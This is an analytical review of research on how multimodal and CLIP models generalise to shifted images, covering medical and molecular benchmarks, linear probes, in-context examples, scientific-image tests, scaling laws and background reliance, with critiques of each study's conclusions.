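| Test | Gemini 1.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaVA-1.5 | Chance | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 48.5 | 47.2 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 94.8 |
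| HAM10000 (skin) | 57.1 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 36.3 | 14.3 | 96.5 |
| NIH-Chest (X-ray) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 29.4 |
| XCOVFour (X-ray) | 39.0 | 19.0 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 25.0 | 95.5 |
| CT-XCOV (CT) | 50.3 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| DrugOOD (mean of four) | 50.6 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 62.3 | 50.0 | 77.6 |
| Average of all nine | 45.6 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 79.9 |

Gemini's average was 7 points above chance and 34 points below that of the specialised methods. Those methods had been trained on labelled images for each task and the large multimodal models had not, so the 34-point gap partly reflects that training.

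The predictions were near-random on the tissue slides and the CT scans, where no model scored above 59 per cent with two possible answers. Zhang and colleagues describe them as near-random on all these datasets, which is wrong for the skin lesions, where Gemini scored four times chance. On XCOVFour, the open models MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL scored 63.3 and 59.1 per cent, while GPT-4 did worse than chance.

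Beating chance on the skin lesions doesn't show much skill, though. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 are ordinary moles. If the test kept those proportions, a model that always answered "mole" would have scored about 67 per cent, ten points more than Gemini.

LLaVA-1.5 had the highest average because it scored 62 per cent on the molecules. Several other models scored exactly 50.0 there, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced test. These four tests are also a strange measure of image recognition, because a drawing shows a molecule's structure but not its effect. The task is closer to predicting an experiment's result than to reading a picture.

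### Did the models misunderstand the question?

Zhang and colleagues considered three explanations for the low scores. The models might have misinterpreted the prompts, their vision encoders might have failed to capture the relevant details, or the models might have lacked a "mapping", the learned link between a visual feature and the medical or chemical term for it.

To test how well the models understood the prompts, the researchers wrote longer ones that named the dataset, explained the task's purpose and described each category. The description of melanoma, for instance, mentioned irregular borders, several colours and a size larger than a pencil eraser, though size is hard to judge in a magnified close-up. The scores for this test first appeared in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,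 2024), which used the older models GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision.

The extra information had no consistent effect. Across the nine tests, it raised the average from 43.3 to 47.0 per cent for Gemini Pro Vision and from 40.2 to 48.9 for Emu-2. It lowered LLaVA's average from 48.8 to 44.2 and GPT-4V's from 38.3 to 19.8. On individual tests, LLaVA gained 26 points on skin lesions and Gemini gained 20 on CT scans.

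GPT-4V's sharp drop in accuracy probably has little to do with its knowledge of medicine or chemistry. With the longer prompt, it scored between 2 and 6 per cent on three of the molecule tests, where random guessing would score about 50. Most of its replies, like those of Kosmos-2 on the same tests, must have matched neither category, perhaps because GPT-4V declined to answer.

The 2025 paper reprints the older models' scores with the longer prompts and subtracts from them the newer models' scores with the standard prompts. As a result, background information appears to lower Gemini's score on skin lesions by 16.1 points. In the 2024 version, which compares Gemini Pro Vision with itself, the change is zero.

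Zhang and colleagues added a comprehension test for the 2025 paper. GPT-4o wrote questions about the prompts, other models answered them, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged 9.0 to 10.0 on each set of questions, while randomly shuffled answers averaged 1.3 to 3.0. But GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, averaged as much as 6.7, so either the questions were easy or the grading was lenient. The test is reasonable evidence that the newer models could follow the text of the prompts, but not that they could recognise an irregular border in a picture.

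### What a linear probe can and cannot show

To find out whether the encoders missed the relevant details, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's image vectors. If z is the vector for an image, a probe gives each category c the score

score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c)

and predicts the category with the highest score. Training sets only the weights w(c) and the constants b(c). If the probe does well on new images, the vectors must contain information that separates the categories.

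| Test | Linear probe on CLIP | Zero-shot CLIP | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 84.0 | 21.9 | 96.5 |
| NIH-Chest | 74.0 | 5.0 | 29.4 |
| XCOVFour | 97.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| CT-XCOV | 83.0 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| DrugOOD, assay | 76.0 | 29.2 | 82.1 |
| DrugOOD, size | 77.1 | 30.8 | 71.4 |
| FMoW (satellite) | 100.0 | 21.1 | 38.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the encoders of the open multimodal models did about as well as CLIP's. They conclude that visual features are unlikely to be the bottleneck, which makes the mapping the most likely one.

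Some of the probe's scores are implausibly high. A linear classifier on general-purpose features is unlikely to classify every satellite image correctly when the best specialised method gets 38 per cent right, or to beat the best method on chest X-rays by 45 points. The probe almost certainly had an easier task, perhaps with fewer categories or with test images very similar to its training images. Six of the seven scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test of about a hundred images. CLIP's zero-shot score of exactly zero on four kinds of X-ray also suggests a fault in the set-up, because CLIP always picks one of the captions it receives.

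If the probe had done equally well on the full tests, we would have quite strong evidence that CLIP's problem is a missing mapping. Zero-shot CLIP also scores each category by multiplying z by a vector, but it gets that vector by running a caption such as "a photo of melanoma" through the text encoder. The probe changes only these category vectors, so if it succeeds where zero-shot CLIP fails, the fault lies in the link between the words and the image features.

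A large multimodal model has more parts that could fail. Its connector may discard details that the encoder captured, or its language model may give them little weight. The language model may also lack useful information about what a dermatofibroma looks like, or may identify one correctly and then answer in the wrong format. The probe's success does not rule out any of these failures. For GPT-4 and Gemini, whose encoders are secret, it does not even establish that the encoder captured the details.

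A probe trained on labels can also learn features that have nothing to do with the disease. If most of the COVID-19 X-rays came from different hospitals or machines than the healthy ones, a probe could separate them by contrast or by markings at the edge of the film. This spurious correlation would raise the probe's score, and a model that did not encode such features would score lower even though they are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

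A better way to find the fault would be to train probes on the encoder's output, the connector's output and successive layers of the language model, all within the same model. A sharp drop in probe accuracy after the connector would mean that the connector loses the information. If the probes were still accurate at the last layer but the model answered wrongly, the language model would have the information but fail to use it.

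### What a few labelled examples changed

If the models lack the mapping, showing them correctly labelled images should help. Zhang and colleagues put two, four or eight in-context examples in the prompt before the test image. They used a simplified version of each test, with equal numbers of images per category and apparently only two categories, so chance in the table below is probably 50 per cent. The simplification would explain why GPT-4 scored 63.4 per cent on NIH-Chest with no examples, compared with 9.8 per cent on the full test.

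| Test | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, eight | Gemini 1.5, no examples | Gemini 1.5, eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOVFour | 45.3 | 84.3 | 74.2 | 79.8 |
| NIH-Chest | 63.4 | 73.6 | 58.5 | 69.3 |
| CT-XCOV | 50.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 81.3 |
| HAM10000 | 54.4 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 75.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 50.4 |
| DrugOOD, protein | 46.3 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 54.6 |
| DrugOOD, size | 30.3 | 35.5 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
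| DrugOOD, assay | 44.7 | 39.5 | 48.8 | 46.5 |

Eight examples raised both models' accuracy on the X-rays, CT scans and skin lesions, but not on the tissue slides. GPT-4's accuracy on XCOVFour rose by 39 points. More examples did not always raise accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues describe a consistent upward trend. Gemini scored highest on XCOVFour with two examples (87.0 per cent), and GPT-4 scored highest on the CT scans with four (65.8 per cent).

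Neither model scored meaningfully above chance on the molecules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples can't supply enough chemical knowledge to predict activity. That is plausible, but some of these scores are too low for a lack of knowledge alone to explain. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4V's score on the assay test fell from 44.7 to 13.9 per cent when it received two examples. Again, many of its replies probably matched neither category.

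The gains on medical images are consistent with a missing mapping, but they could have other causes. Examples show the model what form the answer should take, which alone could raise the score of a model that starts below 50 per cent. They also let the model compare images, so it could match a new X-ray to the most similar example without linking anything in the X-ray to pneumonia.

In-context examples also helped when Zhang and colleagues drew them from a different domain of the dataset than the test images. In the 2024 version, eight such examples raised accuracy on skin lesions by 13.9 points for GPT-4V and 18.2 for Gemini Pro Vision. The abstracts of both versions list domain shift among the weaknesses of in-context learning, but these results are evidence against that.

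### Skewed and misleading examples

The choice of examples mattered more when the labels were unbalanced. Zhang and colleagues gave the same older models eight examples each time but varied how many came from each category. On all three tests, Gemini did worse with every unbalanced mixture than with the balanced one. Its accuracy on XCOVFour fell from 82.8 per cent with four examples of each category to 69.9 per cent with seven of one and one of the other. GPT-4V also lost accuracy on NIH-Chest and CT-XCOV, but on XCOVFour it lost up to 9.7 points when one category had more examples and gained up to 4.1 when the other did.

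Some of these differences are unreliable. With eight balanced examples, GPT-4V's accuracy on the CT scans was 54.0 per cent in this experiment and 43.8 per cent in the main one, although the conditions should have been the same. That gap is larger than any loss the unbalanced examples caused on that test.

Zhang and colleagues also built examples with a spurious correlation between category and domain. Each of the two categories came from a different domain, and the test images reversed the pairing. For instance, a prompt might contain only photographs of horses and paintings of houses, while the test images are paintings of horses and photographs of houses.

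| Model and test | No examples | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, coloured digits | 89.6 | 49.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4V, DomainNet | 85.0 | 73.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4V, HAM10000 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini, DomainNet | 93.9 | 91.9 | 94.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini, iWildCam | 92.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 93.6 |
| Gemini, HAM10000 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 64.3 | 64.6 |

They write that GPT-4V's accuracy fell markedly on the coloured digits and DomainNet, and that Gemini's fell similarly on iWildCam and DomainNet. On DomainNet, however, GPT-4V lost accuracy only when given two examples. With eight, it scored 12 points higher than with none, even though all eight were misleading. Gemini's loss on iWildCam also disappeared with eight examples. Only GPT-4V's loss on the coloured digits persisted at every number of examples.

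Comparing misleading examples with no examples understates the harm, because someone who adds examples expects them to help. On skin lesions, eight ordinary examples raised accuracy by 20.3 points for GPT-4V and 18.2 for Gemini, while eight misleading ones raised it by only 2.0 and 5.9. The two experiments used different samples, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the spurious correlation cancelled most of the benefit. A hospital could easily introduce such a correlation by taking all its tumour examples from one scanner and all its healthy ones from another.

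### Scientific images in 2026

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten much newer models on 161 tasks from life-science laboratory work. The images include gels, in which proteins or DNA fragments of different sizes form separate bands, as well as microscope pictures, evolutionary trees and maps of plasmids (small rings of DNA). The models had to answer in free text, so guessing would rarely succeed. GPT-5-mini graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 99.9 per cent of 4,685 replies.

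Given only the image and the question, the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5 per cent. No model answered even 17 per cent of the tasks correctly on all three attempts. The models' confidence was a poor guide to their reliability, as at most 30 per cent of the answers that a model rated as likely or almost certainly correct were right.

A language model sorted the failures by their main cause. For each model, between 83 and 93 per cent were errors in reading the image, such as miscounting cells, picking the wrong band or misunderstanding the layout of a tree. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for at most 6.4 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, counted five outlined cells when there were six. When asked which features of a plasmid map were above a certain length, GLM-4.6V relied on the typical length of one feature instead of measuring the map.

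Lau and colleagues then let seven of the models write and run code to crop, enlarge and measure the image. The table shows each model's best result.

| Model | Image and question only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 |

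Lau and colleagues infer that the models already had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but could not apply it to an image after a single look. The runs with tools used 10 to 432 times as many tokens, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. But enlarging an image gives a model no new knowledge of biology, so Claude Opus 5's gain of 41 points is hard to explain if its main problem was missing concepts.

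This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' view that the visual features were good enough, but the tasks differ. A feature vector may contain enough information to separate tumours from healthy tissue without encoding the exact number of cells in a picture or the exact position of a band against a scale. A probe trained on category labels would not detect that loss.

The size of the gap between the models and scientists is less clear than Lau and colleagues suggest. They kept a task only if independent experts agreed on the answer or reached a consensus afterwards, so experts were bound to do well on the final set. They also say that experts find the tasks straightforward and can do them by looking, but the experts took 16 minutes per task on average, including the time to write a justification. In one task, the correct ranking depends on one band being 5 per cent stronger than another,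 which was established by densitometry, a way of measuring the darkness of bands with an instrument or software. Four of the ten models judged the two bands equal, and a scientist working by eye might well do the same.

By November the leading models were more consistent. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tested newer models with tools on the same 161 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts were correct. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63, Claude Opus 5.5 with 61 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 60.

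These scores are not directly comparable with the 65.8 per cent that Claude Opus 5 reached in August, because that figure is an average over attempts, which is easier to achieve than solving the same tasks every time. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts and about 75 per cent at least once. It must have solved the other 12 per cent or so once or twice, which puts its average at roughly 67 to 71 per cent. The best average had therefore risen by a few points in three months, and some of that may be due to the different software through which the models used their tools.

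Inspecting an image more did not always lead to a better answer. In one task, models had to find the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, marked "22", on a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and correctly answered 40 to 50 kilodaltons (a unit used for protein weight). Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer by measuring the spot against the scale. Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times, drew grids and guide lines on it, and answered 50 to 70. Artificial Analysis suggests that Grok measured the position of the printed label instead of the spot.

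Like Zhang and colleagues' tests, VIALS-AA has no matched reference test, so a score of 64 per cent measures how difficult the tasks are for a model, not how much accuracy it loses when the images change. Lau and colleagues checked that their tasks were not already online, which reduces the risk of contamination. But gels and evolutionary trees are common in published papers, so a new image of one may not be out of distribution. Measuring the loss in accuracy would require asking the same questions about two matched sets of images, such as clean gels like those in textbooks and the smeared, unevenly lit ones that laboratories often produce.

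## Do larger models and larger training sets close the gap?

"Scale" covers several things that usually grow together: the number of parameters, the number of training images, the variety of those images and the training compute. To separate their effects, researchers have to train many models that differ in only one of these. Companies rarely publish such a series for their large multimodal models, so the best evidence comes from contrastive models trained on public data.

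### A scaling law for shifted images

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained 29 CLIP models on LAION. They used five vision encoders, training sets of 80 million, 400 million and about two billion captioned images, and training runs of 3, 13 and 34 billion images, counting repeats. They tested the models zero-shot on ImageNet and on five shifted tests (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A). Then they took the best model at each level of compute and fitted a power law:

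E = βC^α

Here E is the error rate, C is the total training compute, and β and α are fitted constants. The exponent α is negative, so the error rate falls as compute rises. The last two columns of the table show how much of the error would remain after a tenfold increase in compute.

| Training data | α, ImageNet | α, shifted tests | Error left, ImageNet | Error left, shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
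| LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 78% | 74% |
| OpenAI's collection | −0.16 | −0.24 | 69% | 58% |

More compute raises accuracy on shifted images, but slowly. At the LAION exponent of −0.13, halving the error on the shifted tests takes about 200 times the compute. The OpenAI exponents suggest much faster progress, but they are based on only three models.

The law also implies that the robustness gap, the difference between the two error rates, narrows as compute increases. Suppose a model has an error rate of 30 per cent on the reference test and 40 per cent on the shifted tests. With ten times the compute and the LAION exponents, these rates fall to 23.3 and 29.7 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.4. Even if both exponents were −0.11, both error rates would fall by the same proportion and the gap would shrink to 7.8 points.

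Effective robustness is another matter. Write E_r for the error on the reference test and E_s for the error on the shifted tests, with exponents α_r and α_s. Eliminating C from the two power laws gives

log E_s = constant + (α_s / α_r) × log E_r

This is a straight line, with a slope of about 1.2 for the LAION models. A model that follows both laws moves along the line as its compute grows and never rises above it, so it gains no effective robustness relative to other models trained on the same data. Cherti and colleagues similarly describe closely aligned improvements on ImageNet and the shifted tests.

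### Larger encoders and more images, taken separately

The individual results in the next table show which kind of scale narrowed the gap. All the models trained on 34 billion images, counting repeats, from the two-billion-image set. The number after the slash in each model's name is the patch width in pixels.

| Vision encoder | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | Five shifted tests | Gap | Gap without ImageNet-A |
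|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 88 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| B/16 | 87 | 70.2 | 58.6 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| L/14 | 304 | 75.2 | 67.6 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| H/14 | 632 | 78.0 | 71.1 | 6.8 | 3.9 |

The gap roughly halves from the top of the table to the bottom, but the number of parameters is only part of the reason. B/16 has almost the same number of parameters as B/32, but it cuts the image into four times as many patches and needs about four times the computation per image. Its gap is 2.4 points smaller. H/14 has twice as many parameters as L/14 and the same patch size, and its gap is only 0.8 points smaller.

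ImageNet-A also accounts for most of the narrowing. Accuracy on it rose from 25 to 59 per cent between B/32 and H/14, which contributes 4.5 of the 7.1 points by which the average gap shrank. Steep gains are usual there, because the test consists of a ResNet-50's mistakes. On ImageNetV2, which nobody filtered in this way, the gap narrowed from 8.3 points to 7.2. (The changes in these averages mean more than their levels, since some of the shifted tests have far fewer classes than ImageNet.)

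The effect of more training images depended on the encoder. The table below shows the average gap after training on 34 billion images, counting repeats, from each of the three sets.

| Vision encoder | 80 million images | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| B/16 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| L/14 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 7.6 |

With 25 times as many different images, B/32 gained 9.5 points on the shifted tests, but it gained slightly more on ImageNet, so its gap did not shrink. L/14 gained 13.3 points on the shifted tests, and its gap narrowed by 3 points. Longer training on the largest set also narrowed L/14's gap, from 11.4 points after 3 billion images to 7.6 after 34 billion.

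Comparing those of these models that reached similar ImageNet accuracy in different ways also gives a rough check on effective robustness. L/14 scored 69.3 per cent on ImageNet after a short run on the 400-million set, and B/16 scored 69.0 after a run eleven times as long. They averaged 57.5 and 57.1 on the shifted tests, so the larger encoder had almost no advantage beyond its ImageNet accuracy. Another pair suggests that a larger encoder helps somewhat. L/14 trained for a long time on the 80-million set scored 64.8 on ImageNet and 54.2 on the shifted tests, while B/32 trained equally long on the 400-million set scored 64.1 and 50.1. But those two models also differ in patch size and in how often each image was repeated.

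### When the source of the images matters more than the number

The different exponents for LAION and OpenAI's collection are hard to explain by size or method. Cherti and colleagues used the same architectures as OpenAI and nearly the same training procedure. An L/14 model scored 75.5 per cent on ImageNet when trained on OpenAI's 400 million images and 75.2 per cent when trained on two billion LAION images. Cherti and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's way of collecting images brought its data closer to ImageNet. LAION's creators kept images whose captions scored as a good match under an existing CLIP model, which may explain why the LAION models improved faster with compute at finding the right image for a caption.

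The source of the data also affects which shifts a model handles well. OpenAI's best CLIP model averaged 73.7 per cent on the five shifted tests, compared with 71.1 for the LAION-trained H/14, which has a larger encoder and was trained on five times as many images. Without ImageNet-A, however, H/14 averaged 74.1 and OpenAI's model 72.9, and H/14 led by 6 points on sketches. OpenAI's model also takes larger images, which may help it with the small or half-hidden objects in ImageNet-A. These results fit Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution.

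Scale helped on some tests of specialised images and not on others. Between B/32 and H/14, accuracy rose from 47 to 72 per cent on a set of satellite images and from 24 to 43 per cent on aircraft models, but fell from 59 to 54 per cent on a two-choice test of lymph node tissue slides. A larger encoder probably can't make up for the shortage of captioned tissue slides in training data collected from the web.

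Zhang and colleagues were more pessimistic about model size, concluding that enlarging a model may not be enough to improve its generalisation. They tested CLIP models with encoders of different sizes on DomainNet, OfficeHome, NICO++, TerraIncognita and SVIRO, which contains computer-generated images of car interiors. They did not find the steady improvement expected from scaling laws, and accuracy declined notably on TerraIncognita and SVIRO.

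That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is a weak test of it. It covers one family of contrastive models and no instruction-tuned ones, because too few sizes of the other models were public. It also has no reference tests, so it cannot show whether the gap widened. On TerraIncognita, CLIP was at about chance in the main comparison. A decline at that level provides little evidence about generalisation, because the models may have failed to connect the class names to night-time photographs of animals. The results also do not contradict the LAION scaling laws, which describe averages over variations on ImageNet, where the objects are common on the web.

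### Rare objects need exponentially more examples

A larger training set collected from the web will contain more pictures of things that are rare online, but perhaps not enough for a model to learn them. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 existing tests. They searched the captions of several training sets for each concept, used an image-tagging model to find it in the pictures, and counted the examples where it appeared in both.

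In every CLIP model they tested, zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy(c) ≈ a + b × log₁₀ n(c)

where n(c) is the number of training examples of concept c. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0 and b is 10 points. A concept with 1,000 examples then has an accuracy of 30 per cent, one with 10,000 has 40, one with 100,000 has 50 and one with a million has 60. Going from 30 to 40 per cent takes 9,000 more examples, and going from 50 to 60 takes 900,000 more. Equal gains in accuracy need exponentially more data.

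The formula has a further consequence for the gap between common and rare objects. If a training set has N images and a share p(c) of them contain concept c, then n(c) = N × p(c), and the difference in accuracy between two concepts is

b × log₁₀( p(c₁) / p(c₂) )

N cancels out of the difference. In the illustration, enlarging the set from 400 million to two billion images of the same kind adds 7 points to every concept, so the gap between common and rare concepts stays the same. To narrow it, developers would have to change the mix of images. Collecting from another part of the web may not change the mix much, because Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated (between 0.63 and 0.97) across four datasets, even though their creators had gathered and filtered them very differently.

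Larger models did better on rare concepts than this calculation suggests. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 photographs to test models on 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested were less accurate on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Among the high-capacity models, however, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the more accurate models. Part of the gap may arise because many of the rare concepts are species that are hard to tell from their relatives.

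Difficulty could also explain some of the log-linear relation, if rare things tend to be harder to recognise. Another possible explanation is that common concepts might just have more near-copies of the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a LAION set of 200 million and retrained the model. Accuracy fell, but the relation remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts. Neither experiment added examples of a concept while keeping everything else fixed, so it is uncertain exactly how many more examples a ten-point gain would take. A concept can also be common in the training data while some kinds of pictures of it are rare, and the count doesn't show whether a model that has seen many bananas has seen any sketches of them.

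### Do larger models ignore misleading backgrounds?

A larger model might also be better at telling an object from its usual surroundings. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) studied this inside CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image vector as a sum of a few recurring components, many of which correspond to a recognisable visual feature. They then looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to the wrong class because one component contributed far more than it usually did for that class.

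This search found more than 220 failures. Some came from ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, or from compound names such as "Egyptian cat". Others came from text in the image or from spurious correlations. Dreyer and colleagues measured how often a CLIP model scored a true example of the class higher than one of these distractors. Larger encoders consistently did better, from B/32 up to H/14, but even the largest made such errors. The larger encoders were also better at separating true examples from ordinary images of other classes, so the improvement on spurious cues may be part of a general improvement rather than a specific resistance to those cues.

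The main test of how backgrounds affect CLIP is CounterAnimal, which Wang and others released in 2024. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, split into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. Wang and others used it to compare larger CLIP models with models trained on more data, and attributed the lower accuracy on the second group of photographs to their unusual backgrounds.

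In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that explanation. They point out that the two groups reflect CLIP's own accuracy, and that the animals in them also differ in pose, size and viewpoint. To find out what a CLIP model relied on, they grouped similar patches of each image, blocked the model's attention to one group at a time, and measured how much the score for the predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most influential patches lay mainly outside the animal.

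The B/16 model misclassified 32.1 per cent of the images in the easy group and 46.6 per cent in the hard group. Background-driven errors made up 6.2 per cent of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3 per cent in the hard group, or about 2.0 and 3.4 per cent of each group's images. By this count, backgrounds account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. Most errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

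This count probably understates the role of backgrounds because it includes only mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel that the model identified correctly from the surrounding water. If the same bird were on a lawn, the model might rely on the bird itself and mistake it for a similar species, which would look like an ordinary error of detail. The familiar background would still have caused the difference between the two groups by helping the model with the easy one.

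*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoids this problem by separating the animal from its background before CLIP classifies it. For two of the stronger models, the gap between the groups stayed at about 10 points for one and 6 for the other with or without this step, so backgrounds can't be the main cause in those models. The original claim still holds in part, since every CLIP model tested lost more than 5 points on the hard group, but the mix of reasons differs from model to model.

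### Backgrounds, object size and viewpoint under control

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR to vary these factors one at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings. They then changed factors such as the object's size, viewpoint and orientation, for a total of 396,000 images. New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP B/16 by an average of 24 points, although some of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images. The loss ranged from almost none for three classes to more than 50 points for three others.

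Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 CLIP and SigLIP models on these images. The table shows six of the models' accuracy on the images with new backgrounds, and how many more points they lost when the object was also smaller, seen from another viewpoint or upside down.

| Training data and encoder | New background | Loss, smaller object | Loss, new viewpoint | Loss, upside down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
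| OpenAI, B/32 | 47.9 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 21.1 |
| OpenAI, B/16 | 52.2 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI, L/14 | 56.5 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| LAION-2B, L/14 | 59.7 | 29.6 | 27.5 | 16.5 |
| LAION-2B, H/14 | 60.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| LAION-2B, bigG/14 | 61.6 | 28.1 | 27.4 | 15.9 |

Among models trained on the same data, larger encoders were more accurate in every column once the losses are subtracted, except for a slight dip for H/14 on viewpoint. But they lost about as much as smaller ones when the object shrank or the viewpoint changed. All 18 models lost between 25 and 32 points when the object was smaller. The gap narrowed clearly with encoder size only for upside-down objects, and only among the OpenAI models. With the same training data, bigG/14 was less than 2 points more accurate than L/14 on new backgrounds and hardly narrowed any of the gaps, although its encoder has about six times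 as many parameters.

With new backgrounds, model size barely changed the rate of errors caused by the background, which affected 7.3 per cent of all images for OpenAI's B/32, 7.5 per cent for B/16 and 7.4 per cent for L/14. The larger models made fewer errors of other kinds. When the object was smaller, background-driven errors fell from 30 per cent of all images for B/32 to 22 per cent for L/14.

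### Does the training recipe matter apart from size?

Four of the 18 models have the same L/14 encoder and image size but different training data. The model trained on OpenAI's 400 million images averaged 47.2 per cent over eight versions of COVAR. Models trained on the filtered web collections DFN-2B and DataComp-1B averaged 48.3 and 51.6, and the LAION-2B model averaged 49.8. The DataComp-1B model scored highest although its training set is smaller than DFN-2B and LAION-2B, so the ranking does not follow the amount of data. The 4.4-point range across the four models is larger than the 2.7-point difference between L/14 and the much bigger bigG/14 when both are trained on LAION.

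The training method may also matter. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from seven families, including CLIP, BLIP-2 and SigLIP 2 (the encoder in Qwen3-VL). They used ImageNet-A, as well as photographs of objects with a misleading word attached and generated pictures of animals in odd scenes that a search procedure had selected because they fooled a classifier. The models had to classify images, outline objects and answer questions. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall.

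Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist adversarial examples often did worse than ordinary CLIP. They scored 34.2 per cent on ImageNet-A and 31.6 per cent on one of the tests with misleading words. Taori and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that robustness to synthetic shifts often did not carry over to natural ones.

Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied or better-targeted training data may explain SigLIP 2's lead. The audit cannot confirm this, because SigLIP 2 also differs from CLIP in its training objective, and the researchers did not match the models by size. The question-answering results are even harder to attribute to the encoder, because the researchers used an older answering system built around a small recurrent network for CLIP and PaliGemma 2, which has a modern language model, for SigLIP 2.

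In a more closely matched comparison in COVAR, using B/32 encoders and images 256 pixels wide, SigLIP 2 averaged 43.2 per cent and a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B averaged 44.5. On images with new backgrounds, the background accounted for 36 per cent of SigLIP 2's errors, compared with 24 per cent of the CLIP model's. A larger SigLIP 2 encoder, with about 400 million parameters, averaged 54.3 per cent, compared with 50.0 for the 632-million-parameter H/14 trained on LAION-2B. A good training recipe can thus make up for a smaller encoder, but these results do not show that SigLIP 2's objective is the reason, because an H/14 model trained with CLIP's method on DFN-5B, another filtered collection, scored 54.5.

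### Instruction-tuned models of different sizes

All of these experiments used contrastive models, or encoders taken from larger systems. The 2026 robustness tests of instruction-tuned models by Saxena and colleagues include several sizes from the same families. The table gives accuracy on the original MMBench images and average accuracy on the 133 altered versions.

| Model | Original images | Altered images | Gap |
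|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 86.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 | 87.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 89.0 | 1.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 82.8 | 3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1 | 85.8 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6 | 83.9 | 2.7 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5 | 86.1 | 2.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 86.3 | 2.1 |

In the Qwen family, larger models were more accurate on altered images, but the gap first widened and then narrowed. In the InternVL family, the gap narrowed steadily, but the 14-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 8-billion one on both original and altered images. Saxena and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a function of parameter count.

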